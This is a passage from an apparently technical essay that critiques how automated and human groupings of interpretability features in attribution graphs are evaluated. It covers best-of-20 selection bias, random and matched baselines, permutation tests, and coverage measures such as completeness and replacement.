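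Patel and colleagues did not test whether circularity causes the lead; that explanation is inferred from the design. Another plausible explanation is that text-detection scores may be too close to the highest achievable score to separate two good groupings. When the judge had to match texts to a single feature's description, it scored 85.4%, only about 4 points more than it scored for whole groups. The wrong options were different in that test, so 85.4% isn't an exact ceiling, but the result suggests that errors in the feature descriptions limit the scores of both groupings.

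An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. One model would describe the features for the program to group, and a different model, using other texts, would describe them again for the test. If the program's lead shrank a lot, much of it came from reusing the same descriptions. If the lead stayed about the same, the program would have found similarities that don't depend on one model's wording.

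Even if the program's lead over human groupings were circular, it would be of some use, because people who read an annotated graph often look at the feature descriptions, and groups whose descriptions match are easier to read. But this is a narrower claim than saying the program groups features better than a person does. Groups can also score well on both tests without explaining the computation, as they did on arithmetic prompts.

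### Comparing a person's descriptions with a program's

Arora and colleagues instead kept the groups fixed and varied who described them. The groups were eight supernodes that researchers had selected by hand for the Dallas prompt in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An expert annotator and a language model received the same information about each group, and each wrote separate descriptions of the input tokens that activate the group and of its effects on the next token.

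A simulator then scored the descriptions. For inputs, it predicted how much each token in the prompts contributes to the group's activity. For outputs, it predicted how much the group raises or lowers each candidate next token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true values $t_i$ and the predictions $p_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2 \, \sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}}$$

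Here $\bar{t}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the averages. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true values, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them.

| Group | Inputs: human | Inputs: model | Model's lead on inputs | Outputs: human | Outputs: model | Model's lead on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | +0.157 | 0.610 | 0.946 | +0.336 |
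| location | 0.618 | 0.771 | +0.153 | 0.579 | 0.739 | +0.160 |
| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | +0.048 | 0.477 | 0.810 | +0.333 |
| capital | 0.907 | 0.928 | +0.021 | 0.792 | 0.828 | +0.036 |
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | −0.054 | 0.951 | 0.997 | +0.046 |
| say a capital | 0.853 | 0.797 | −0.056 | 0.518 | 0.727 | +0.209 |
| say a location | 0.545 | 0.465 | −0.080 | 0.656 | 0.846 | +0.190 |
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | −0.228 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.000 |
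| **Mean** | **0.779** | **0.774** | **−0.005** | **0.648** | **0.812** | **+0.164** |

Arora and colleagues conclude that the model's descriptions are about as good as the annotator's for inputs and "vastly better" for outputs. For inputs, the model's descriptions scored higher on four groups and the annotator's on the other four. The annotator's average lead is 0.005, with a standard error of about 0.045. The annotator's descriptions scored higher on all three "say" groups, but three groups are too few to conclude much from. For outputs, the model's descriptions scored higher on seven groups and tied on "say Austin". Their average lead is 0.164, with a standard error of about 0.046.

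The comparison between the model and the annotator was uneven, however. The model wrote 20 descriptions of each kind for every group, and the table reports the one with the highest score. Arora and colleagues do not mention giving the annotator several attempts. They also do not describe a separate set of prompts for the final score, so the reported score is the same one used to select the description.

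The simulators weren't neutral either. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the model's descriptions and made the predictions used to score them, so it may have phrased the descriptions in a way that was especially easy for it to use. For inputs, the simulator was a version of Llama trained on descriptions written by a language model.

### How the best of 20 tries raises a score

Suppose that the scores of a writer's descriptions follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If we take $n$ independent descriptions and keep the best, its expected score is

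$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n \sigma, \qquad c_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. For one try, $c_n$ is 0. It is 0.85 for three tries, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for 20 and 1.97 for 25. The best of 20 descriptions therefore lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the writer's average.

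We can use this to estimate how much the scores would have to vary to produce the model's lead on outputs. If the model's average description scored 0.648, the same as the annotator's, the best of 20 would reach 0.812 with a standard deviation of (0.812 − 0.648) / 1.87, or about 0.09. Arora and colleagues don't report the spread of the 20 scores, but they do report that going from 5 to 20 tries gave "substantial gains" for input descriptions, which would not happen if the tries were nearly identical. The calculation is rough, since correlations can't exceed 1 and so aren't exactly normal, but a spread of 0.09 is quite plausible.

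On inputs, the same reasoning counts against the model. If it needed 20 tries to match the annotator, its typical description was probably worse.

Extra tries raise the score because picking the top scorer favors both descriptions that really are better and descriptions that happen to fit the particular texts in the test. If the true quality of the descriptions has standard deviation $\sigma_q$ and the luck has standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the total spread is $\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$. On average, only the fraction $\sigma_q^2 / \sigma^2$ of the gain remains when the chosen description is tested on new texts. With a $\sigma_q$ of 0.06 and a $\sigma_e$ of 0.08, $\sigma$ is 0.10 and the best of 20 appears to be 0.187 better than average. The real improvement is 36% of that, or about 0.07.

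#### A comparison with separate test texts

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed the tools that ADAG uses for input descriptions. They compared a program with a human expert on 100 random neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The program and the expert each wrote descriptions from one set of texts and chose the best on a second set. The researchers then scored the chosen descriptions on a third set, so that lucky results on the second set could not raise the final score.

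The program's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. The program's scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, so Choi and colleagues repeated the scoring with a larger Llama model without that training. The program's descriptions still scored higher, but by less (0.38 to 0.34), and did better than the expert's on 65 neurons.

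They also measured how much of the best description's score was due to luck. For 100 neurons, the best of 25 descriptions scored only 0.04 lower on new texts than on the texts used to choose it, so most of the gain from selection was apparently real. One neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab" in "stab". Five descriptions of it scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86, and only the best one identified the fragments. Picking one of the five at random would have given an average score of 0.25.

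So ADAG's scores may not owe much to luck either, but the comparison with the annotator would still be unfair. Choosing among 20 descriptions also gives the program a real advantage that depends on the number of tries, and a person who wrote 20 would improve too. Choi and colleagues reduced this problem by letting their expert see the simulator's scores and revise, but the expert still wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, compared with the program's 25.

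### Rules for a fair test

A study that compares groups should have the same describer write all the descriptions, as Patel and colleagues did. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a result comes from a well-chosen group or a well-written label. The groups should stay the same when a study compares describers, as in Arora and colleagues' work.

Researchers should give the program and the person the same number of tries, choose each one's best description on one set of texts, and report its score on another. They can also reasonably compare 20 cheap tries by a program with a person's single expensive one, because people would use the program that way. That result compares two procedures at a given cost and is little evidence of who writes better descriptions.

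Feature detection should use held-out members. In Patel and colleagues' test, the describer has already seen the description of the feature that the judge must find. If the group's features have nothing in common, the describer can simply list their topics, as in "Texas, loans and commas", and the judge can find any member from the list. To prevent this, researchers can remove one feature from the group, have the describer summarise the rest and ask the judge to find the missing one. The description "Texas", based on four features about Texas, will make a fifth easy to find, whereas a list of four unrelated topics won't help the judge find a fifth.

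This requires groups of at least three features, because in a group of two the describer would have only one to summarise. The restriction probably wouldn't change the human scores much. When Patel and colleagues counted only supernodes with three or more features, the human groups' feature detection score was 66.7%, almost the same as before.

The judge should be a different model from both the describer and the program that formed the groups. At least one test should also use evidence that the program did not sort by. Text detection currently comes closest to this, but researchers should draw its texts separately from those used to write the descriptions and include some that activate the features only moderately. *Beyond Top Activations*, a study of how people rate feature descriptions, reports that tests limited to the most strongly activating inputs give unreliable results. For example,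 the description "'stop' after 'don't'" can look perfect if all the strongest examples contain "don't".

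## What a random grouping scores

Guessing scores 10% on feature detection and 50% on text detection. Patel and colleagues randomly grouped the features in each pruned graph, and these groupings scored 22.1% and 54.7%. A program that scored 20% on feature detection would therefore beat guessing but do slightly worse than random grouping.

Researchers can calculate the chance level in advance from the number of options in a question, but they have to measure the random-grouping score because it also depends on the describer, the judge and the choice of wrong options.

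### Why random groups beat guessing

The main cause is probably that the describer has already seen the feature that the judge must find and can name its topic. The advantage is limited because a short description can't mention every member of a larger group. If the judge recognises a share $q$ of the members and guesses the rest, its score is $q + 0.1(1 - q)$. A score of 22.1% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.13, or roughly one member in seven or eight.

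The leak helps the judge less in text detection, where a score of 54.7% means the judge found about 2.7 of the five correct texts, compared with 2.5 by guessing. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, random groupings scored 50.3% on text detection, which is practically chance, but still scored 19.7% on feature detection.

The shared prompt makes even randomly chosen features look related, but this doesn't directly raise the random score, because the wrong options come from the same graph and have the same things in common. On the Dallas prompt, "American places" fits the wrong options as well as it fits the members. The shared prompt can raise the score only indirectly, when a random group happens to contain near-duplicates that one short phrase covers, and near-duplicates among the wrong options reduce this effect. If the wrong options came from other prompts, the shared prompt would raise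 the random score a lot.

Using held-out members would remove the leak and also help check the test itself. In a random group, chance alone determines which of the ten features belongs, so no judge can average better than 10% at finding the held-out one. If random groupings scored 15%, the judge would have to be getting other information, perhaps from the order of the options.

### The distance from random to perfect

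If we put the random-grouping score $r$ in place of the chance level in the rescaling formula, a score $s$ becomes the share of the distance from random to perfect that a grouping covers:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{s - r}{1 - r}$$

For the human groups on feature detection, this is (0.666 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.221) = 0.445 / 0.779, or about 57%.

| Grouping | Feature detection | Rescaled | Text detection | Rescaled |
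|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.1% | 0% | 54.7% | 0% |
| Human | 66.6% | 57% | 81.8% | 60% |
| Program, top 50 | 80.8% | 75% | 81.7% | 60% |
| Program, top 100 | 83.1% | 78% | 82.1% | 60% |

Rescaling can't change the order of the groupings within a test, since they all have the same $r$. It makes the two tests easier to compare. The human groups' raw score is 15 points higher on text detection than on feature detection, but most of that difference comes from the higher starting point. (Chance corrections for measures of agreement between two groupings have the same form.)

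The formula assumes that a score of 100% is reachable, which is doubtful for text detection. If the maximum were 85.4%, the judge's score on single features, we would replace the 1 in the denominator with 0.854, and the human groups' score would rise from 60% to 88%. So a rescaled 60% could mean that a grouping is mediocre or that it is nearly as good as the feature descriptions allow. The maximum for feature detection must be at least 93.4%, because the program reached that score when it grouped features from the whole graph. Since the two maximums may differ, we can't conclude much from comparing the human groups' 57% on feature detection with their 60% on text detection.

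Rescaling doesn't remove the effect of the choice of judge either. With Claude as the judge, the human groups score 48% on feature detection and 44% on text detection, even when we use Claude's scores for random groups as $r$.

### What the random grouping should keep

Patel and colleagues drew their random groups from the whole pruned graph, so these groups probably contain many weak features that neither the annotators nor the top-50 run of the program would have used. Patel and colleagues don't report how large the random groups were.

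The wrong options differ too. The program's wrong options include the grammar and punctuation features it leaves out, so many of them are easy to reject. A random grouping leaves out a random mix of features, so some of its wrong options are about Texas.

A program that discarded the grammar features and grouped the rest at random could score well above 22.1%, because its descriptions would all be about American places and its wrong options would often be about commas. This kind of selection may account for some of the gap between real and random groupings in the 15-graph comparison, but the published scores aren't enough to determine how much.

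Researchers can separate these effects by making the random grouping share more properties with the real one. (Statisticians call the assumption that a result is no better than such a baseline the null hypothesis, and often call the baseline itself "the null".)

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a higher score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | The number of options | A judge that learns nothing from the description |
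| Random groups from the pruned graph | The prompt and the pool of features | A score that comes only from describing members the judge is then tested on |
| Random groups of the same sizes | Also the number and size of the groups | An advantage from having small or large groups |
| Shuffled labels | Also the choice of which features to group | An advantage from leaving out awkward features |
| Groups matched for layer and influence | Also each group's mix of early and late, strong and weak features | Groups that only separate layers or levels of influence |
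| Grouping by shared token | The token on which each feature is active | A grouping that only recovers where features are active |
| K-means on the descriptions | The descriptions and the number of groups | A gain that a standard clustering method would also give |

Shuffled labels would be the most informative addition to the 15-graph comparison. On the Dallas prompt, a shuffle would randomly assign the annotator's 21 features to five groups of the same sizes as the real ones and keep the same wrong options. Any difference in score between the real and shuffled groups would then come from which features the annotator put together.

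Grouping by shared token is a useful check because it's easy to compute and sensible. On the Dallas prompt, it would put all the features active on "Dallas" in one group and all those active on "capital" in another. A person might draw some of the same groups. But it would group features for the city with any Texas features active on the same word, and it couldn't separate "say Austin" from "say a capital" if both are active on the last token. A program that does no better than this rule has added little to what anyone could read off the graph.

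#### Earlier uses of matched baselines

Researchers who use probes faced the same choice. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. A high score may mean that the model represents the property, or only that the probe has learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word the same random tag every time it appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task "selectivity".

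On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe can memorise nearly arbitrary tags, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Accounting for the baseline can reverse a ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). Patel and colleagues used a single random score for all their groupings, whose ranking could also change if each were compared with random groups of the same sizes as its own.

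*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two controls to test probes trained to separate internal states that recover an answer from those that fail. Success rates vary with a state's position, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The first control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and beating it shows that the probe uses more than position. The second shuffles the true labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this second control, which shows that they can distinguish states at the same position. The equivalent for supernodes would be to shuffle features within a layer.

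### A permutation test

A grouping might beat even a well-chosen baseline by luck. To check for this, a permutation test compares the grouping's score with the scores of many random groupings.

Suppose a graph has six features and a program sorts them into three pairs. Six features can form three pairs in 15 ways, so we can score all of them. If the program's pairing scores higher than the other 14, the probability that a randomly chosen pairing would score as high is 1/15, or about 0.067. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so even a perfect grouping could not pass on a graph this small.

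Larger graphs have far too many groupings to list, so we draw $B$ of them at random. If $b$ of these score at least as high as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

Suppose a program's grouping scores 67% and two of 99 random groupings score at least as high. Then $p$ = (1 + 2) / (1 + 99) = 0.03.

It is wrong to leave out the 1s and calculate $b/B$, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the program is no better than random, its score is equally likely to take any of the $B + 1$ places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability $1/(B + 1)$. Calculating $b/B$ would give that probability as zero. With 20 random groupings and a 5% threshold, a grouping no better than random would count as significant under $b/B$ in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5% of the time.

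The test is valid for any number of draws, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, but the number of draws limits how small $p$ can get. The minimum is about 0.048 with 20 draws and about 0.0099 with 100. The formula is exact if all the draws are different. If draws can repeat, it slightly overstates $p$, which makes the test conservative.

To test all 15 graphs together, researchers would generate a random grouping for each graph, average the scores as they did for the real groupings, and treat that average as one draw. If they keep the best of five runs of the program, each draw must also be the best of five random groupings. Patel and colleagues report only an average random score, so readers can't calculate $p$ from their paper, but the human groups are more than 44 points ahead on feature detection, so the result is hardly in doubt. A permutation test would be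 more useful with a closer baseline, such as shuffled labels, or for comparing the program with the annotators.

For that comparison, we can swap the human and program scores at random within each graph and see how often the average difference is as large as the real one. Fifteen graphs allow 32,768 patterns of swaps. But we should swap the scores for closely related prompts together, such as the three about Michael Jordan, which leaves nine separate units and 512 patterns. That is still enough for a $p$ as low as about 0.002.

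#### Testing individual groups

Testing each supernode separately requires many more random groups. The annotators made about 99 supernodes across the 15 graphs. The Bonferroni correction for 99 tests divides the 5% threshold by 99, and $p$ can get that low only with at least 1,979 random groups per supernode.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this cost by combining weak evidence from many groups. They clustered the neurons of image classifiers and compared each cluster with just 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. From each cluster's percentile $p_i$ among the random sets, they calculated

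$$F = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

where $n$ is the number of clusters and a low percentile means a good cluster. Random clusters would give an $F$ of about 0.98, and a higher value means that unusually many clusters beat most of their random counterparts. The calculation treats the clusters as independent. This is only roughly true of supernodes, since a feature that joins one supernode is no longer available to the others.

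The clusters were reliably more coherent than random groups, meaning that their neurons responded to shared features of the image, except when the shared feature was the image's class. Clusters also ranked near the top unusually often for importance, meaning how much the network's performance fell when a cluster was removed, but they were not always more important than random groups on average. A rank shows whether a group beat the random sets but not by how much, so a study of supernodes should report both the ranks and the average difference.

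#### Assumed and measured baselines

Some tests compare a score with a baseline that researchers assume rather than measure. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether a concept such as "striped" affects whether a neural network classifies an image as a zebra. They trained a simple classifier to separate the network's activity on striped images from that on random images, and used the direction separating the two to represent the concept. The score is the share of zebra images for which moving the network's activity slightly in that direction makes "zebra" more likely.

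Even a random set of images gives a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5.

Later work measured the baseline. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) shuffles the labels on the concept images and recalculates the direction. The resulting scores are not normally distributed, and the t-test underestimates how much they vary. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compares a concept's scores with those of random image sets, which often average very close to 0.5, so assuming a baseline of 0.5 did little harm on average. With supernodes, using the chance level as the baseline for feature detection would be off by 12 points.

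### Baselines that are too easy or too hard

Beating an easy baseline shows only that a grouping isn't a typical random draw. Almost any systematic rule would beat it, including sorting features by the first word of their descriptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar warning about sentiment probes, which beat guessing by a wide margin but did not significantly beat probes on untrained copies of the same model.

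A random baseline can be easier or harder to beat depending on where the random sets come from. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested circuits, which are small parts of a model that researchers believe carry out a particular task. They compared the damage from removing a circuit with that from removing random circuits of the same size. When they drew the random circuits from the rest of the model, removing each of the four published circuits they tested in trained models did significantly more damage. When they drew from the whole model, including the circuit itself, this was no longer true of one of the four, which predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

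Drawing from the whole model is harder because a random set can include parts of the circuit. The same overlap matters in small attribution graphs. If a graph has 42 features, a random set of five will include on average 0.6 members of any given group of five. (Tests that steer a group and compare it with matched controls have to make this choice too.)

A baseline can also be too hard to beat. Shi and colleagues tested whether a candidate circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour better than random circuits of various sizes. Large random circuits do well because they include most of the model, and many contain the whole candidate circuit. If 30% of them contain it, we can't expect the candidate to beat much more than 70% of them, so falling short of 90% wouldn't count against it.

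Matching on too many properties causes the same problem for supernodes. Suppose each feature in a group of four has only one possible stand-in with the same layer, token and influence. Choosing at random between each feature and its stand-in gives 16 possible sets, one of which is the original group. On average, a set keeps two of the four original features, and it may score well because of them. Even if the original group scored highest, $p$ could be no lower than 1/16.

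Matching can also remove part of what makes a group good. "Dallas" features belong together partly because they are active on the word "Dallas". If every random group must share a token too, the real group's advantage over them no longer reflects this. The comparison then measures what a program adds to a simple token rule, not how coherent its groups are. Likewise, a program may have found good groups even if it only ties with k-means on the descriptions, a method that takes less compute.

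Critics of control tasks also argued that a baseline may not isolate what it is meant to. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random tags don't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read an untrained model, so the control score reflected the model as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded with the model's help, which does not require the same tuning of the probe.

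The random-grouping score $r$ is similarly ambiguous. A better describer can fit more unrelated topics into a sentence, and a better judge can make more use of them, so $r$ may rise even though the groups are as meaningless as before.

Shi and colleagues used random circuits of many sizes, which suggests a way to avoid relying on a single baseline. Researchers could move 10% of the features in the real grouping to other groups at random, then 20%, and so on up to a full shuffle. If the score falls steadily, the test can detect small mistakes in a grouping. If the score barely changes until half the features are misplaced, a tie between a person and a program, like the one on text detection, is weak evidence that their groups are equally good.

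## Coverage and group size

When Patel and colleagues ran their program on the whole pruned graph for each of the 15 demonstration prompts, it grouped about six times as many features as the human annotators did. If each graph has about 585 features, the annotators grouped about 6% of them and the program about 35%. The program's supernodes were also more than five times as large as the annotators'. Comparing two such groupings by a single score isn't fair, because the test changes with the number of features left out.

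Patel and colleagues also ran the program on only the 50, 100, 150 or 200 most influential features. These runs show how the scores change as the program groups more of the graph:

| Grouping | Features grouped | Supernodes | Features per supernode | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Program, top 50 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
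| Program, top 100 | 48.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Program, top 150 | 68.1 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| Program, top 200 | 88.5 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Program, whole graph | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |

Feature detection rises by only about one point from the top-50 run to the top-200 run, then by more than 11 points in the full run. Text detection hardly changes. The program's final clean-up phase doesn't cause the jump, because feature detection also rises from 83.2% to 92.3% without it. Group size alone is not a good explanation either, because the average supernode nearly tripled in size between the top-50 and top-200 runs without a similar jump.

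### Missed members among the wrong options

A more likely explanation is that the wrong options come from ungrouped features. If an annotator groups five basketball features on a Michael Jordan prompt and never opens fifteen others, one of those fifteen can appear as a wrong option. The judge then reads "basketball", finds two descriptions that fit, and about half the time picks the one that counts as wrong. This can't happen if the program groups all twenty together.

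We can estimate the size of this effect by calculating how a perfect judge would score. We assume that each graph has 585 features and that the full run is exactly right, so 207.5 features belong to 8.3 equal groups of 25 and the rest belong to no group. We also assume that every human group lies inside one of these groups, and that the test draws its nine wrong options at random from all the features the grouping left out.

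An average human group has 33.7 / 6.6, or about 5.1, features, so 19.9 of its 25 true members are still among the 551.3 ungrouped features. Each wrong option therefore has a probability $p$ of 19.9 / 551.3, or 3.6%, of being a true member. If $M$ of the nine wrong options are true members, a perfect judge has $M + 1$ equally good answers and picks the expected one with probability $1/(M + 1)$. On average, its score is

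$$E\left[\frac{1}{M+1}\right] = \frac{1 - (1-p)^{10}}{10p}$$

For the human groups this is about 85%. At least one wrong option would be a true member in about 28% of the questions. The same calculation for the other runs gives:

| Grouping | True members left out, per group | Perfect judge | Actual score | Actual as a share of perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 19.9 | 85% | 66.6% | 78% |
| Program, top 50 | 21.2 | 85% | 80.8% | 96% |
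| Program, top 100 | 18.2 | 86% | 83.1% | 97% |
| Program, top 150 | 15.9 | 87% | 82.8% | 95% |
| Program, top 200 | 14.1 | 88% | 81.9% | 93% |
| Program, whole graph | 0 | 100% | 93.4% | 93% |

The perfect judge's scores, like the real ones, are nearly flat up to the top 200 and then much higher. So the program's groups may be no better in the full run than in the top-50 run, even though their score is 12.6 points higher.

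The calculation also explains why the text detection scores are flat. If one of the five wrong texts actually belongs to the group, it makes the judge miss at most one of its five picks. Under the same assumptions, a perfect judge would score about 97% on the human groups and 98% on the top-200 run. The full run's cleaner set of wrong options would add only two or three points, which is too little to detect given how much the scores vary between runs.

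On these assumptions, missed members don't explain why the annotators scored lower than the program in the runs of similar size. The human groups and the top-50 groups have almost the same perfect score, yet the human groups scored 14 points lower. Reusing feature descriptions is still a plausible cause of that difference.

The 85% is only illustrative and is sensitive to the assumptions. If the true groups were half as large (12.5 features each), fewer members would be left out and a perfect judge would score 94% on the human groups. The describer was also given the member that the judge must find, so its description may fit that feature better than the missed ones. But annotators may leave out near-duplicates of the features they group, which would be especially hard for a judge to tell apart from the ones they include.

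The most important assumption is that every run draws its wrong options from the whole pruned graph. Patel and colleagues describe the wrong options as ungrouped features from the same graph, but this doesn't specify whether the smaller runs also draw from the whole graph. The top-50 run might draw only from the 23 or so features that the program examined and rejected. The wrong options for its groups would then include almost no missed members, while those for the human groups would still include them. This could lower the annotators' score by about 15 points, roughly the program's entire lead. How each run draws its wrong options is worth checking in the released code before relying on that lead.

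#### Leaving out small groups

Patel and colleagues did check whether small groups distort the scores. Their main results count only supernodes with at least two features, and they repeated the scoring with minimums of three and four:

| Grouping | Feature detection (at least 2 / 3 / 4 features) | Text detection (at least 2 / 3 / 4 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.1% / 21.9% / 21.4% | 54.7% / 54.8% / 54.9% |
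| Human | 66.6% / 66.7% / 69.2% | 81.8% / 82.3% / 82.9% |
| Program, whole graph | 93.4% / 92.2% / 92.9% | 83.2% / 81.8% / 81.8% |

Raising the minimum group size makes little difference. With a minimum of four, the program's lead on feature detection shrinks from 26.8 points to 23.7, and the human groups move 1.1 points ahead on text detection. So a handful of tiny groups isn't responsible for the low human score. But the human groups are still much smaller than the program's, and the features that the annotators skipped are still not in any group, so this check doesn't address the problem of missed members.

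### What coverage measures

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of features in supernodes, but this share depends on how far down the list of features the program goes. In the top-50 run, the program grouped 54% of the features it received. It grouped 49% of the top 100, 45% of the top 150 and 44% of the top 200. If the graphs average 585 features, it grouped about 31% of those below the top 200. Weak features are less likely to fit a group, so including more of them lowers the share even when the program applies the same standard.

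This affects a comparison that Patel and colleagues made between neurons and transcoder features. On 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", with different cities, they ran the same program on graphs of each kind:

| Unit | In the graph | Grouped | Ungrouped | Share grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 116.0 | 21.6% |
| Transcoder features | 44.6 | 26.8 | 17.8 | 60.2% |

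A neuron can have positive or negative activity and may respond to different things in each case. The researchers therefore described the two cases separately and used the description that matched the neuron's sign on the prompt. They conclude that many neurons don't represent a clean concept. That is plausible because many neurons are polysemantic, but the neuron graphs were also more than three times as large. Patel and colleagues kept 150 neurons per graph so that the program would group a similar number of each.

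In the top-150 run on the demonstration graphs, the program grouped 45% of the transcoder features, about twice the share for neurons. The prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that depth accounts for some of the gap between 21.6% and 60.2%, and the type of unit for much of the rest.

The neuron groupings also sometimes lacked important groups. For a prompt about Burlington, the neuron version had no Vermont supernode, though the transcoder version did and a two-step answer has to pass through Vermont. The two versions grouped similar numbers of features, so comparing those counts alone would not show that the group was missing.

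High coverage isn't always better. ADAG's coverage is 100% by design, but an annotator who leaves out generic features may well produce a clearer diagram.

#### Completeness and replacement

Two scores from Neuronpedia measure coverage by how much of the graph's computation passes through the chosen features. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the first version of the probe-prompting paper, defines them as follows:

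- **Completeness** is the share of the direct input to the graph's nodes that comes from chosen features or from the prompt's tokens.
- **Replacement** is the share of the influence running from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes through chosen features all the way.

Both scores count features outside the chosen set as error, along with the parts of the computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

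In an invented example, the output "Austin" gets 50% of its input from a "say Austin" feature, 30% from a Texas feature and 20% from ungrouped features. The "say Austin" feature gets 60% of its input from the Texas feature and 40% from ungrouped features. The Texas feature gets 80% from the token "Dallas" and 20% from ungrouped features. The shares of explained input are therefore 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, and a plain average puts completeness at about 0.73. To find replacement, we multiply along each path back to the token:

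$$\underbrace{0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.8}_{\text{through ``say Austin'' and Texas}} + \underbrace{0.3 \times 0.8}_{\text{through Texas only}} = 0.48$$

Replacement is lower because a path counts only if every step on it is explained, so the losses multiply.

Suppose the missing 40% of the input to "say Austin" comes from a single feature, which gets all its input from the prompt's tokens. Adding this feature to the chosen set raises completeness to 0.90 and replacement to 0.68. A new feature creates paths without removing any, so replacement can't fall. Completeness tends to rise too, because more of each node's input comes from chosen features.

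On the Dallas prompt in the revised paper, Birardi and Paulo's program grouped 458 features and reached a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. The human annotation grouped 21 features and reached 0.70 and 0.30. Because the program's set is so much larger, we would expect it to score higher even if its features were less well chosen. The human set does well for its size, since it contains under 2% of the graph's 1,182 features and still explains 70% of the direct input.

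A better comparison would score the program's 458 features against 458 random ones and against the 458 most influential ones, and do the same for the annotator's 21 features, using sets of 21. Without these baselines, we can't tell from either pair of scores how well the program or the annotator chose features.

The scores also say nothing about how well the chosen features are sorted into groups. In the first version, Birardi sorted the same 39 features from a Michael Jordan graph in three ways: by how they respond to probe prompts, by the similarity of their activity, and by layer. Completeness was 0.81 and replacement 0.49 for all three. The groupings did differ in other respects. The share of features in a group that were most active on the same token was 0.43 for the probe method, 0.18 for similarity and 0.30 for layer. (The probe method uses these peak tokens to form its groups, so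 it had an advantage on this measure.)

Even a set containing every feature wouldn't reach a score of 1, because the transcoder's errors remain. For the five full graphs in the first version, completeness averaged 0.90 and replacement 0.70. These maximums vary between prompts, with replacement ranging from 0.63 to 0.73, so a replacement score of 0.50 can be a better result on one graph than on another.

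Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. For the Dallas prompt, the first version reports a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.57, apparently with 39 features. The revised program used 458 features and got a slightly lower replacement score. The two versions probably used different graphs or chose quite different features.

#### Counting features by their influence

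Coverage can also be the share of the graph's total influence that the grouped features carry. If $I_f$ is the influence of feature $f$, $G$ the set of grouped features and $P$ all the features in the pruned graph, then

$$\text{coverage by count} = \frac{|G|}{|P|} \qquad\qquad \text{coverage by influence} = \frac{\sum_{f \in G} I_f}{\sum_{f \in P} I_f}$$

If five features have influences of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5, a grouping that includes only the first two covers 40% of the features but 70% of the influence.

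Real graphs have a similar imbalance. In Birardi and Paulo's Dallas graph, the 10 most influential features had a combined influence of 0.051, the top 21 had 0.073, the top 100 had 0.146 and the top 200 had 0.197. The top 200 therefore had less than four times the influence of the top 10. An annotator who starts at the output and follows the strongest edges may cover a much larger share of the influence than of the features. Patel and colleagues report only feature counts for the 15 graphs, so the annotators' 6% probably understates how much of the computation they covered.

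### Broad and narrow labels

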